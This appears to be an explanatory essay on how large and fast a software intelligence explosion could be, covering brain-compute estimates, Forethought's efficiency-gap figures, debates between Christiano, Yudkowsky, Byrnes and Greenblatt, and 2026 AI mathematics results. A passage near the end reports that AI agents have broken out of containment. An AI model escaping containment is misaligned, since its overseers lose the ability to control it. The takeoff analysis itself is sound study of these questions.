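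There must be some limit to how much AI software can improve. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) points out that no software could give a basic calculator the abilities of a top human expert. Estimates of this limit start from the human brain, the one system that has already learned to do expert work. Researchers calculate how much computation a person's learning takes, then guess how much software could improve on the brain.

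### Computation in a human lifetime

The calculation multiplies the brain's computing power by the number of seconds a person spends learning. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy and considered four ways to estimate the computing power:

- Count the operations needed to imitate the brain's mechanisms closely enough to reproduce what it does.
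- Take a part that computers can already roughly imitate, such as the retina, and scale up to the whole brain.
- Start from the brain's energy supply. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information (Landauer's principle), which caps the number of operations the brain can afford.
- Use the amount of communication inside the brain as a clue. Carlsmith discussed this method only briefly.

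Carlsmith gave most weight to imitating the brain's mechanisms, which suggests that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second would be enough. The best guess was 10^15, with less than a 10% chance that the task needs more than 10^21. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a lifetime of learning comes to

10^15 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP.

Counting only the first ten years gives about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The uncertainty about the brain's computing speed matters far more than the choice of years, since Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s puts the 30-year total between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP.

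These figures describe what would be enough with the right software, which might be very hard to write. Carlsmith warns that they aren't minimums, because the most efficient way to do a task may not resemble the brain's. They also leave out memory and what is needed to move data.

The lifetime figure leaves out evolution, which some people consider the brain's real training run. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel replies that the human genome holds only about 3 gigabytes, while the parameters of a leading AI model take up terabytes. Evolution could therefore have supplied good settings and goals for learning, but not most of what a person knows. Finding those settings still took an enormous search.

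Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is as much computation as a human brain does in 500 lifetimes by the central estimate, or in 5 to 50,000 lifetimes across Carlsmith's range. If the largest runs have kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4 came out in July 2025, they will have reached about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026.

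Grok 4 and a person learned different things, so the factor of 500 doesn't measure a gap in efficiency. Grok 4 can recall more facts and use more languages than any person, but it can't do all the intellectual work that people can.

### Forethought's estimate

Forethought estimated how much room for improvement will remain when AI can first automate all of AI research, as an input to a simulation of takeoff. It assumes that developers train this first system with 10^28 FLOP, and that the finished system does as much as a human expert with the same computing power. The training compute is 10,000 times the 10^24 FLOP of a human lifetime, which makes the system's training 4 orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning. Because both FLOP figures are uncertain, Forethought uses a range of 2 to 6 orders of magnitude.

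A training run of 10^28 FLOP may be practical soon. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects that by the end of 2027 a Microsoft site in Wisconsin could do more than 225 GPT-4-scale training runs each month. If training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the site could perform 10^28 FLOP in a little over two months.

The next step is to estimate how far human learning is from the best possible. Forethought lists seven ways to improve on it.

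| Source of gain | Reasoning | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| More data | People get very little data for the size of their brains | 10–100,000 |
| More relevant data | An AI expert spends at most about 8 hours a day on relevant, focused learning | 3–10 |
| Better data | Excellent teaching speeds up learning, and AI could prepare even better material | 3–300 |
| Fewer physical constraints | Signals in the brain travel slowly, and each synapse (a connection between nerve cells) adjusts using only nearby information | 3–100 |
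| Human variation | Combining the best mutations from many people would produce a better brain | 3–10 |
| Better learning rules | Evolution searches blindly, and the rules have to fit in the genome | 3–30 |
| Coordination | People communicate through language, while copies of an AI could share their internal states | 3–10 |

Multiplying the lowest values gives 10 × 3^6 = 7,290, or about 4 orders of magnitude. The highest values give

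100,000 × 10 × 300 × 100 × 10 × 30 × 10 = 9 × 10^13,

or about 14. Forethought considered 14 extremely high and suspected that it had counted some gains twice, so it lowered the top of the range to 10. Adding the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude between the first system and the brain gives a total of 6 to 16.

By that total, Forethought means that the same 10^28 FLOP could produce a much more capable system. With the best possible software, the run would be equivalent to one of 10^34 to 10^44 FLOP with the first system's software. The total does not mean that someone could eventually train the first system with 10^16 times less compute. That would be only 10^12 FLOP, which a modern graphics chip can do in about a thousandth of a second. The efficiency gap for matching the first system's ability could be far smaller.

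### How well the estimate holds up

The largest factor, which comes from using more data, relies on the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Forethought treats each of the brain's roughly 10^14 synapses as a parameter and assumes that a person takes in one data point per second, or 10^9 in thirty years. Under the rule, a network of that size should be trained on 2 × 10^15 data points, which would take more than 60 million years at one per second. Besiroglu used the scaling law behind the rule to calculate that a smaller network trained on more data could match the brain with 4.5 orders of magnitude less compute.

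Taken literally, that means about 3 × 10^19 FLOP would be enough to match the brain, roughly a thirtieth of what GPT-2's training probably took. The result is so low because the scaling law describes Transformers, and a Transformer trained on only 10^9 tokens would be a poor language model however large it was. People do far better with so little data, so the brain must follow a different curve, and nobody knows how much the brain would improve with more data. Forethought acknowledges that the brain may scale quite differently. The other six factors alone multiply to between 3 and 9 orders of magnitude.

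Some of the gains also overlap. For instance, letting synapses use more than nearby information is one way to improve the learning rule. In orders of magnitude, the combined gains in experiments by Gundlach and colleagues and by Patel and Han were only about a quarter to three quarters of what multiplying the separate gains would predict. Applying the same discount to all seven of Forethought's factors would reduce its range from 4–14 orders of magnitude to about 1–10. The discount is only a rough guide, because those experiments tested quite different changes on small models, but it suggests that Forethought should have lowered the bottom of its range as well as the top.

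However, all seven factors are unlikely to be at the bottom of their ranges. If the factors were independent and each were equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, their product would have a 90% chance of being between 6.6 and 11.2 orders of magnitude. This calculation is only as reliable as the ranges, which Forethought says involve a fair amount of guesswork.

No measured improvement in training efficiency comes close to 10 orders of magnitude. Forethought mentions a 100-fold gain for GPT-2 over three years and says it found no examples of much bigger gains. Even the estimated 22,000-fold gain for language models between 2014 and 2023 is only 4.3 orders of magnitude. But these gains come from about a decade of work, so they are weak evidence of where progress will end. Light sources improved by 16 orders of magnitude between the argon flash and the best modern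 lasers, on a measure with no nearby limit.

The total rises or falls by one order of magnitude with each tenfold change in the assumed 10^28 FLOP. If a training run the size of Grok 4's were enough, the range would fall from 6–16 orders of magnitude to about 5–15. If the first system needed 10^30 FLOP, the range would rise to 8–18. A smaller run is plausible if weaker AI systems find many of the easy software improvements first, which Forethought considers possible.

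The brain estimate matters just as much. If training compute is fixed at 10^28 FLOP, Carlsmith's range alone implies that the first system is 2 to 6 orders of magnitude less efficient than a person. Forethought also uses 2 to 6 orders of magnitude, so its range doesn't allow for error in the 10^28 figure.

### Is the brain already close to the limit?

Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has worked on neuroscience and deep learning, argues in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* that AI software is unlikely to improve suddenly by many orders of magnitude. His reason is that AI researchers rediscovered the kind of solution evolution had already found, large neural networks. Evolution experimented with nervous systems for hundreds of millions of years and arrived at similar solutions in distantly related animals.

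Cannell also expects software to catch up with hardware quickly. Video game programmers took only a few years to learn what each new generation of machines could do, and a modern game engine is unlikely to run on an Atari 2600.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky believes that the brain's software is less than 1% efficient. One of his arguments is that a nerve cell can perform only about 100 steps in a row each second, while a chip can perform a billion. Some tasks take much less computation when done as a long series of steps than as many operations at once. Cannell replies that a chip doing one thing at a time wastes nearly all of its transistors, which is why AI developers use chips that do many things in parallel.

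Much of the argument concerns energy. Yudkowsky estimates that the brain uses about half a million times the minimum energy physically required for its computation. Cannell estimates that the brain performs 10^14 synaptic operations per second on 10 watts. A millionfold improvement in efficiency would leave about one electronvolt per operation, which Cannell considers too little for reliable conventional computing. An earlier post by Cannell made such strong claims about the brain's physical efficiency that a reader offered a prize for checking them, as *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* describes. Some critics rejected Cannell's account of the energy lost in sending signals.

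That dispute has little bearing on software, because the energy used per operation doesn't determine how many operations a task needs. Energy may not be a serious obstacle anyway, since the electricity for a computer that used 1,000 times as much power as Cannell's figure for the brain would cost about a dollar an hour, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

The argument from evolution is more relevant, but evolution had to build brains out of living cells. Forethought notes that a brain can't use the same parameters in different parts of its network, as a Transformer does. Evolution can also get stuck with a poor design, such as the giraffe nerve that runs down the neck and back up again to end close to where it started. Chips have constraints too, though, and a developer improving software on a fixed stock of chips can't develop hardware and software together, as evolution could with the brain.

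Cannell estimates that training a human-level system on graphics chips takes 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4's training used five times the top of that range and still didn't produce AGI, so its training methods were probably less efficient than human learning. If the brain is at the limit and the first human-level system takes 10^28 FLOP, 2 to 4 orders of magnitude of improvement remain. Cannell's position therefore rules out most of the gains Forethought expects beyond the brain, but the first system could still be much less efficient than the brain. Byrnes expects brain-like AI to need far less compute than either Cannell or Forethought assumes.

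### Learning from less data

People need far less data than AI does. According to *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026), children receive 10 million to 100 million words during early development, while many current language models train on 1 trillion to 10 trillion. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), about a contest to train models on child-sized amounts of text, puts the difference at 3 or 4 orders of magnitude. Patel compares 200 million tokens for a person by adulthood with tens to hundreds of trillions for the leading models, close to a millionfold difference.

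Children also learn from what they see, hear and touch. Patel estimates that counting this sensory data would raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which would shrink the gap to about a thousandfold. But blind and deaf people receive much less sensory data and develop the same general intelligence, so Patel doubts that sensory data explains much of the gap.

The brain's size doesn't seem to explain the gap either. In the original Chinchilla scaling law, limited model size accounts for about 45% of the avoidable loss of a model that makes the best use of its compute, and limited data accounts for the other 55%. An infinitely large model would have none of the first part, so the second could grow 1.82-fold without making the total worse. The loss from limited data shrinks as D^(−0.28), where D is the number of training tokens. The model could therefore manage with

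1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

times less data. Patel rounds this to 10 and concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve.

Better training methods can somewhat reduce the amount of data a model needs. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model could get from 200 million tokens of web text with unlimited compute. Repeating the text or enlarging the model helped at first, but then the models began to memorise their training text and got worse at predicting new text. A penalty on large parameter values, up to 30 times as strong as usual, prevented this. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models (an *ensemble*) helped further.

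Kim and colleagues estimated by extrapolation that standard training would need 5.17 times as much text to match an ensemble of an unlimited number of unlimitedly large models. A model trained to imitate an ensemble eight times its size retained 83% of the ensemble's improvement. When they trained an existing model further on mathematical text, an ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens beat standard training on 73 billion, which they count as a 17.5-fold saving.

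Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports a tenfold gain in data efficiency within a few weeks of work. An ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total learned as much from 100 million tokens as a standard model does from a billion.

These savings require more compute. The Q Labs ensemble has 180 parameters for every token of text, while the Chinchilla rule is one parameter for every 20 tokens. By Forethought's count, the brain has about 100,000 synapses for every data point. A person's advantage over current AI is therefore much larger in data than in compute, and closing the data gap by building bigger models could increase training compute. The experiments cover about one order of magnitude of the data gap, which can't simply count towards Forethought's 6 to 16 orders of magnitude because those concern compute.

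The third BabyLM contest limited models in its main track to 100 million words of text and a billion words of training, counting repeats (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*). Many entrants arranged the text in a curriculum, but the most effective approaches changed the network's design or what it learned to predict. Models trained on so little text still couldn't reliably learn a new task from examples in a prompt. The network components needed for this develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, far more language than a child hears.

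A single ratio can't fully describe the difference between children and models, because the difference changes with experience. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) finds that children get more out of each additional word of input as they grow, while language models don't. The quality of what children hear may matter too. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on individual children's language input and found that the models' performance at predicting text was related to those children's language outcomes. That is consistent with Forethought's expectation that better data would speed up learning, but it doesn't show whether the gain would be 3-fold or 300-fold.

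Vision seems to be the main difficulty in learning the names of objects. *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (2026) trained models on 2,441 hours of video recorded from 48 children's viewpoints. The models learned to match names to objects, but they did far better when they started with a vision system trained on images from the internet. Children learn to see without that help, but researchers don't yet know how to train an equally good vision system on the same footage.

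## Would the first AGI software cause a sudden jump?

People learn from far less data than AI systems do, so a much better learning method than today's probably exists. If somebody finds it, or reaches AGI some other way, AI's abilities could jump suddenly or rise over many years. We can't tell which from the size of the first AGI's efficiency gap, because a large gap leaves room for fast gains afterwards but also makes the first version weak or expensive.

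Suppose the best possible software could do the work of 100 human experts on one data center's chips. If the first AGI's software is 100 times less efficient, it needs the whole data center to do the work of one expert. If it is half as efficient as the best possible software, the same data center does the work of 50 experts from the first day, but later software improvements can at most double that. The table shows how many experts' work the data center would do if efficiency improved at a steady percentage rate.

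| First AGI's software | First day | After one month | After 2½ years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold gap, closed in one month | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 100-fold gap, closed in five years | 1 | 1.08 | 10 | 100 |
| Twofold gap, closed in five years | 50 | 51 | 71 | 100 |

Closing the 100-fold gap in a month would mean doubling efficiency every four and a half days, which would give competitors and governments almost no time to react. If it took five years, efficiency would improve 2.5-fold each year. This is slightly slower than the threefold yearly fall in running costs that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to better algorithms, so it would look like a continuation of existing progress.

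With the twofold gap, most of the change comes on the first day, and how sudden it is depends on what the data center could do the day before. If older software already did the work of 40 experts, the AGI's 50 is an ordinary upgrade, but if the older software could do none of that work, the data center gains the capacity of 50 experts at once.

### The case for continuity

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano argued that a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI will nearly always come first. The worse version is easier to build, and many people are trying, so somebody will build it sooner. It may be slow, unreliable or expensive, but it will still be useful, and its successor will replace something almost as good. Christiano predicted that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about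 19% a year, so people would notice the effects of AI well before the fastest growth began.

Machines also have advantages over people, such as speed, size and easy copying. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) summarises how Christiano would argue against a sudden jump when developers speed up and copy the first human-level system. Developers can use these advantages earlier, to make up for whatever their AI still does badly. OpenAI did something like this when it used 172 times as much compute to raise o3-preview's score on ARC-AGI. If developers always do so, the first AGI will be expensive, because they will reach human level as soon as money and hardware can compensate for poor software.

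AI Impacts went through the arguments for a jump one at a time. It started from the observation that large jumps are rare in other technologies and asked whether AGI was likely to be an exception.

The "one algorithm" argument is that intelligence may be simple enough to discover in a single step. Evolution found it fairly quickly, and the kinds of thinking needed for Go may be most of what other intellectual work needs. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things without causing large jumps. It would change its mind given strong evidence both that intelligence is unusually simple and that simple inventions tend to cause jumps. It also notes that deep learning may already be that algorithm. If so, the remaining work is mostly adding hardware, which usually brings gradual progress.

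Another argument is that a new technology can "start high". The first aeroplane was about 40 feet wide, and aeroplanes did not have to grow to that width from near zero. AGI might likewise have some important new ability at full strength from the beginning. But wingspan could start high because hardly anyone cared about it. AI Impacts argues that an important ability would also show up in broader measures that already have a history, such as how well a company turns resources into profit. A sudden rise in those measures would be a jump in an existing trend, which is rare.

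"Deployment scaling" refers to how easily people can copy software. Millions of AGIs could exist soon after the first one. AI Impacts notes that the same is true of a new audio player, each copy of which merely replaces a slightly worse audio player. Copying can therefore only enlarge a jump that something else has caused. AI Impacts concedes that human-level software would spread very fast if somebody developed it today, because it would be much better than whatever else the hardware was running.

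AI Impacts answers several other arguments in similar ways.

| Argument for a jump | AI Impacts' reply |
|---|---|
| Humans achieve far more than other apes after a short period of separate evolution. | Evolution wasn't selecting for science or engineering, and much of human success may come from sharing knowledge in groups. |
| Small differences in brain size seem to bring large gains in some skills, so extra hardware might do the same for AI. | If hardware gives such cheap gains, developers will be using a great deal of it before they reach AGI. |
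| Anyone with enough compute to find and train an AGI can run a vast number of copies. | Each copy replaces slightly worse software. |
| An AI that matches people at every skill a job needs will far exceed them at some. A self-driving car that is safe enough overall may be much better at noticing bicycles. | This should happen whenever one technology replaces another, yet large jumps are rare. |

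Nearly all of these replies assume that AGI will resemble other technologies, so they would tend to fail together if it doesn't. AI Impacts finds none of the arguments for a jump convincing but considers the question open.

### The case for a jump

Eliezer Yudkowsky long expected a small team to build a system that went from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within days, weeks or months. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he argued that because human brains are so inefficient, and human institutions even more so, AI would become much better than people at AI research and rapidly improve itself. When Yudkowsky and Christiano debated takeoff in 2021, they disagreed partly about how thoroughly the world exploits its opportunities. Christiano thought competition would leave few large, profitable improvements for one group to find.

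Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, also expects a small group to reach superintelligence suddenly, but he doesn't think this requires AI to improve itself. Superintelligence here means AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He believes that large language models (LLMs) will never reach it, but that some other learning method will, probably one that resembles the cortex, the brain's outer layer.

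The cortex consists of roughly 100 million similar units, each with about six layers of cells. Byrnes regards it as more or less one general learning method, and its design has to fit in a fairly small genome. Humans invented farming, science and computers with that one design, which has evolved little since our common ancestor with chimpanzees. They can also learn new jobs without a redesign. A person can learn to control an unfamiliar robot within hours, whereas today's developers might need a research project to prepare an AI for the same work. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of how the cortex does this, and none has led to a program with comparable abilities. Byrnes concludes that there is a fairly simple and very powerful method that nobody has discovered yet.

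The method would also need little compute. Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch, using about 1,000 times less compute than LLM training used in 2022. Training GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the new system would need around 2 × 10^22. That is 50 times less than the central estimate for a human lifetime and 500,000 times less than Forethought assumes for the first AI that can automate AI research. One card might need many months, so Byrnes expects researchers to use something like ten H100s for a couple of weeks. At full speed, ten H100s perform about 1.2 × 10^22 operations in two weeks, which is close to the estimate based on GPT-4. A commenter on the post put the 2025 price of 3 × 10^23 FLOP at $200,000, which implies a cost of about $13,000 for Byrnes's training run.

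Byrnes's most unusual estimate is that reaching superintelligence might take zero to 30 person-years of research, or up to two calendar years, once the method can do things that are clearly relevant to AGI and that LLMs can't do. A single training run might even reach both milestones in the same week. In the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, by contrast, AI systems do millions of person-years of research to make the same progress.

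A formula that Nick Bostrom proposed in 2014 makes the disagreement clearer:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the effort going into better AI, and recalcitrance is how strongly the problem resists that effort. Forecasters who expect LLMs to take off suddenly usually think recalcitrance will be high and rising, but that AI researchers will put in even more effort. Byrnes thinks recalcitrance will be very low once the right method appears, so a modest effort will be enough for a sudden takeoff.

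Byrnes thinks the method could have gone undiscovered until now, although he admits that profitable inventions rarely go unnoticed for years. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. Researchers were also confused about cause and effect in statistics for decades before Judea Pearl and others supplied a fairly simple framework.

One commenter disputed that the cortex is evidence of an undiscovered method. Brains can't learn exactly as artificial networks do, so researchers might not recognise a method they already know when they see it in the brain. The commenter cited Beren Millidge, who has worked in neuroscience and believes that machine learning has already uncovered many of the cortex's secrets. Several alternatives to the Transformer perform about as well as it does but not clearly better, which suggests that all these architectures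 share some limit. A new method might remove that limit, or the limit could mean that most further gains will come from scale.

### Fast optimization as an argument for a jump

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes argues that the modest gains in LLM learning methods since 2018 count in favor of a sudden takeoff. They seem at first to count against one, since they suggest that there is little left to find. But if people get close to the best possible efficiency soon after they start using a method, they will also do so with the method that leads to AGI, and its first working version will be nearly at full strength, as in the last row of the first table.

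Christiano holds an even stronger version of the premise. In 2018 he wrote that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the computers, data and other tools of 2017, could probably have come close to the best AI of 2017 in about three years. Their 60 person-years of work would have replaced 27 years of AI research. If software always catches up this quickly, its quality depends mainly on hardware, which improves smoothly.

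Byrnes makes an exception for new methods that are hard to discover. The method everyone uses can then remain much worse than one nobody has found, even though the first working version of each method is close to the best that method can do. The switch from the LSTM to the Transformer fits this description.

That precedent was fairly gradual, though. Because the Transformer's advantage grew with compute, developers gained most of it over several years as they built larger data centers. Five years passed between the first LLMs and GPT-4. Byrnes expects a brain-like method to move faster because it wouldn't depend on collections of human text or on huge training runs, so researchers could test ideas quickly and cheaply. A method discovered now could also use the large data centers that already exist. But nobody can check how much data or compute a method needs before it is discovered.

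The premise is open to doubt too. Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun found a sixfold saving after more than 90 earlier records. One commenter on Byrnes's post argued that the modest gains point to a *slower* takeoff, because AI systems improving their own software would soon run out of improvements and have to wait for more chips. That follows if LLMs themselves become AGI. Byrnes's conclusion requires a new method, and the modest gains within LLMs are little evidence of whether one exists.

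### Crossing the human range

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said in a reply to *Foom & Doom 1* that he expects people to build a worse version of any new method before they build the efficient one. The first version might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top experts, while already beating them at some tasks. Developers would then have to close that 1,000-fold gap in efficiency.

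Progress in LLM training gives a rough idea of how long this could take. It would take three years at Ho's best guess of a tenfold gain in efficiency a year, and 13 to 15 years at the 1.6- to 1.7-fold yearly gain that Gundlach and Whitfill estimate for matching GPT-2. AI researchers could shorten either time, and a new method may well improve at a different rate from LLMs.

If the efficient version needs ten H100s, a version 1,000 times less efficient needs 10,000, which large AI companies already have. Greenblatt therefore expects someone with a large cluster to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU.

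Byrnes and Greenblatt both use game-playing programs as evidence. One such program, AlphaZero, starts with no knowledge of how people play and learns by playing against itself. Byrnes argues that getting such a system to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but making it strongly superhuman afterwards takes very little. Greenblatt measured how much compute that later improvement takes, expressing skill in standard deviations (SD) of ability among human Go players. A player 2 SD above the median is better than about 98% of them.

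AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, was rated about 2,400 after 15 hours of one training run, roughly the level of the thousandth-best human. By hour 40 it had reached 4,000, somewhat better than the best human. It gained about 1.9 SD from 2.7 times as much compute, or about 4 SD per tenfold increase. Greenblatt thinks this estimate makes progress look too fast, because the program's settings change during a run in ways that speed up the later gains, and because the network was too small to make the best use of its compute. The final AlphaGo Zero used a larger network and apparently needed more compute to reach the same two ratings.

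Allowing for this, Greenblatt estimates a gain of 2 to 4 SD per tenfold increase in compute. A skilled player is 2 SD above the median, and a strongly superhuman one might be 7.5 SD above it. Covering the 5.5 SD between them would take roughly 24 to 560 times as much compute, though Greenblatt gives the range as 30 to 300. The largest training runs have been growing about fivefold a year, so an increase of 30 to 300 times would take two to three and a half years, or about a year if training efficiency also improves tenfold a year.

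Greenblatt expects even slower progress for AI in general, at about 1.2 SD per tenfold increase in compute around the level of top humans. If that rate applied to the whole 5.5 SD, AI would need nearly 40,000 times as much compute. The range from 30 to 40,000 is too wide for the evidence from Go to settle the question, but Go does show that crossing the human range can take a lot of compute even when it takes few new ideas. Byrnes's argument therefore depends heavily on the method needing very little compute to begin with, in which case a 300-fold increase may still be feasible.

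Greenblatt also expects developers to combine a new method with imitation of human text, which would make its early versions useful sooner. Byrnes thinks imitation would hinder learning. If Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she asks what he means, and a reflex that made her repeat it would probably slow her learning. Greenblatt answers that people learn a great deal by imitation without noticing. Either way, the important question is whether developers can find *some* use for the text, even if the brain's own method has none.

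Byrnes compares LLMs to the Go programs before AlphaGo, which played well but not at the top level, and compares the new method to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt thinks this analogy supports a slower takeoff. It implies that LLMs will first automate a large share of human work, and that the new method will then overtake the best people over a year or two, using vast computing resources rather than a small team's few graphics cards.

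Byrnes's main reply is that a slow takeoff needs a bottleneck. Byrnes can't see what would let the method do impressive work but keep it short of superintelligence, even after hundreds of person-years of experiments. If researchers get stuck on a detail, they can look it up in the roughly 100,000 existing papers on how the brain works. Greenblatt considers this possible but unlikely. Greenblatt also thinks one could explain the core of modern LLMs in about 30 pages, yet they took many years to develop.

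### Useful parts or a missing last piece

Another commenter argued that evolution must have built the brain in many separately useful steps, because it keeps a change only if it helps the animal that has it. If there were 20 such steps, researchers who had found only some of them might have an AGI that was extremely expensive to run, or one with the abilities of an unskilled worker, and each remaining step could be hard to find. The commenter added that one step might still account for most of the value, so the argument isn't decisive.

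A reply compared the brain to a steam engine. Engineers improved the steam engine step by step, and each version worked. But somebody who copies a modern engine piece by piece may have a machine that does nothing until the last piece is in place. Researchers who copy the brain aren't following evolution's route, so they may not get its useful intermediate stages.

Byrnes accepts that a brain-like system will work badly before it works well. But he argues that without all the essential parts, it wouldn't do anything LLMs can't already do, so it wouldn't look impressive until it was nearly finished. He also doubts that developers could improve LLMs by adding individual parts of the brain, because they already know about the useful ones, such as learning from errors in predicted reward. The commenter still sees no reason why most of the 20 steps should come before the threshold rather than after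 it.

The history of engines and lamps partly supports both sides. Newcomen's engine was useful at an efficiency of 0.5%, and most of the improvements came later. But Newcomen wasn't competing with a good engine of another kind. A brain-like AI would have to outdo LLMs before many people noticed it, and by then it might have far fewer improvements ahead of it.

### What the events of 2026 change

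When Byrnes wrote in June 2025, the Riemann hypothesis was a good example of a valuable discovery that nobody had made. The problem, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859, even though solving it would bring lasting fame and a million-dollar prize. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI model Claude. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct.

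Byrnes's example still works in one respect, because the problem stayed unsolved for 167 years despite the rewards for solving it. But Byrnes also anticipated the objection that it would have been solved if companies had spent billions on it, and answered that this was possible but not certain. The problem was solved 17 months later, after AI companies had applied their models to famous problems.

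Byrnes had also suggested that the proof might be simple, as many proofs are in hindsight, but so far it isn't. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and cites a number theorist's remark that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Difficult discoveries may often be difficult because they need many parts, which weakens the analogy with a simple core of intelligence. Mathematicians may still find a shorter proof.

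The first version of the proof was about 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, as Rubinstein records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. This 220-fold reduction was faster than the improvement of the imaginary AGI that becomes 100 times more efficient in a month. The length of a proof is much easier to improve than the efficiency of an AI system, because a computer can check every attempt. Even so, the first working design was extremely wasteful, and AI helped remove most of the waste within a week.

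The proof is a more serious problem for Byrnes's claim that LLMs would stall. Byrnes argued that LLMs get almost all their power from imitating human text, so existing human knowledge forms a natural ceiling. A proof that nobody had found in 167 years is above that ceiling. There has been no sign of a stall since. Braverman wrote in December that AI capability was still accelerating (*Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, 2026).

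But the test in *Foom & Doom 1* was whether an AI could plan a company, found it and build it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue with no human help. Byrnes never claimed that LLMs would fail at mathematics in particular, and Alpöge guided Claude for months. In August, after OpenAI's models had solved ten major problems, Gowers (2026) observed in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that LLMs still didn't seem better than all humans at every part of mathematics. If they were, their speed would have produced far more results. In October, dynomight (2026) estimated in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days* that AI made mathematical work only about 50% more productive, because it was still bad at some parts of the job. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, raises the possibility that a model could solve the hardest problems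 in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

The proof surprised forecasters. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and professional forecasters had put the chance of AI solving any further Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2026 at 10%. But the proof followed a series of weaker results. An LLM first solved a fairly famous problem in May. In August Anthropic reported that Claude couldn't resolve the Riemann hypothesis but had found a new partial result while trying. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, another Millennium problem. Progress was very fast, but a slightly worse version came first each time, as Christiano would have predicted.

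There have been other warnings. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago, sceptics found it wildly implausible that a superintelligence would emerge from a basement without notice. They expected AI agents to break out of containment and solve Millennium problems first, and both have now happened. Yudkowsky called the Riemann proof "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Byrnes expected superintelligence to arrive while life was much as it was in 2025, and a world with such warnings is already different from that. However, these warnings are about LLMs, and a brain-like method could still appear without any warning of its own.

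The rest of Byrnes's case is untested. People still learn from far less data than LLMs do, and no one has built a brain-like system that could show whether a gaming card and 30 person-years are enough. Byrnes counts the 30 person-years from when the new method does something that LLMs can't. As LLMs improve, that point moves closer to superintelligence, which makes the estimate easier to meet but the jump over existing AI smaller. The new system would then be more like AI Impacts' audio player, which replaces one that is almost as good.

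Byrnes answers that moderately capable AIs wouldn't use up the opportunities open to a much more capable one. Even if they had worked all over the world for five years, a later system equivalent to a million sped-up geniuses could outbid or overpower them. This is true only if the final step is very large, and Christiano and Greenblatt expect many smaller steps.

The strength of today's LLMs also affects who would find a new method. Byrnes expected people to make the discovery, with LLMs remaining ordinary research tools like a search engine or a programming library. But an AI that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis may also be able to help find a better learning method, which would make the discovery more likely to happen at a company that already has the strongest models and the largest data centers than in a basement.

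## Automated AI research and the speed of takeoff

AI could also improve very quickly without a brain-like learning method if AI systems take over the research. Better AI software doesn't increase the number of human researchers, but it lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who then find the next improvement sooner.

This feedback becomes a software intelligence explosion only if software has a lot of room to improve and the AI workforce grows at least as fast as improvements get harder to find. Forethought estimates that software will have 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of room to improve when AI first automates AI research.

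### When the loop speeds up

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give a simple example in their March 2025 article for Forethought. One AGI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of AI software. After two months, the same hardware can run two AGIs. The pace after that depends on how many papers each further doubling takes.

| Papers needed for each doubling | Months for each doubling | r | Progress |
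|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 | 0.6 | slows down |
| 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 | 1 | stays steady |
| 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | 1.7 | speeds up |

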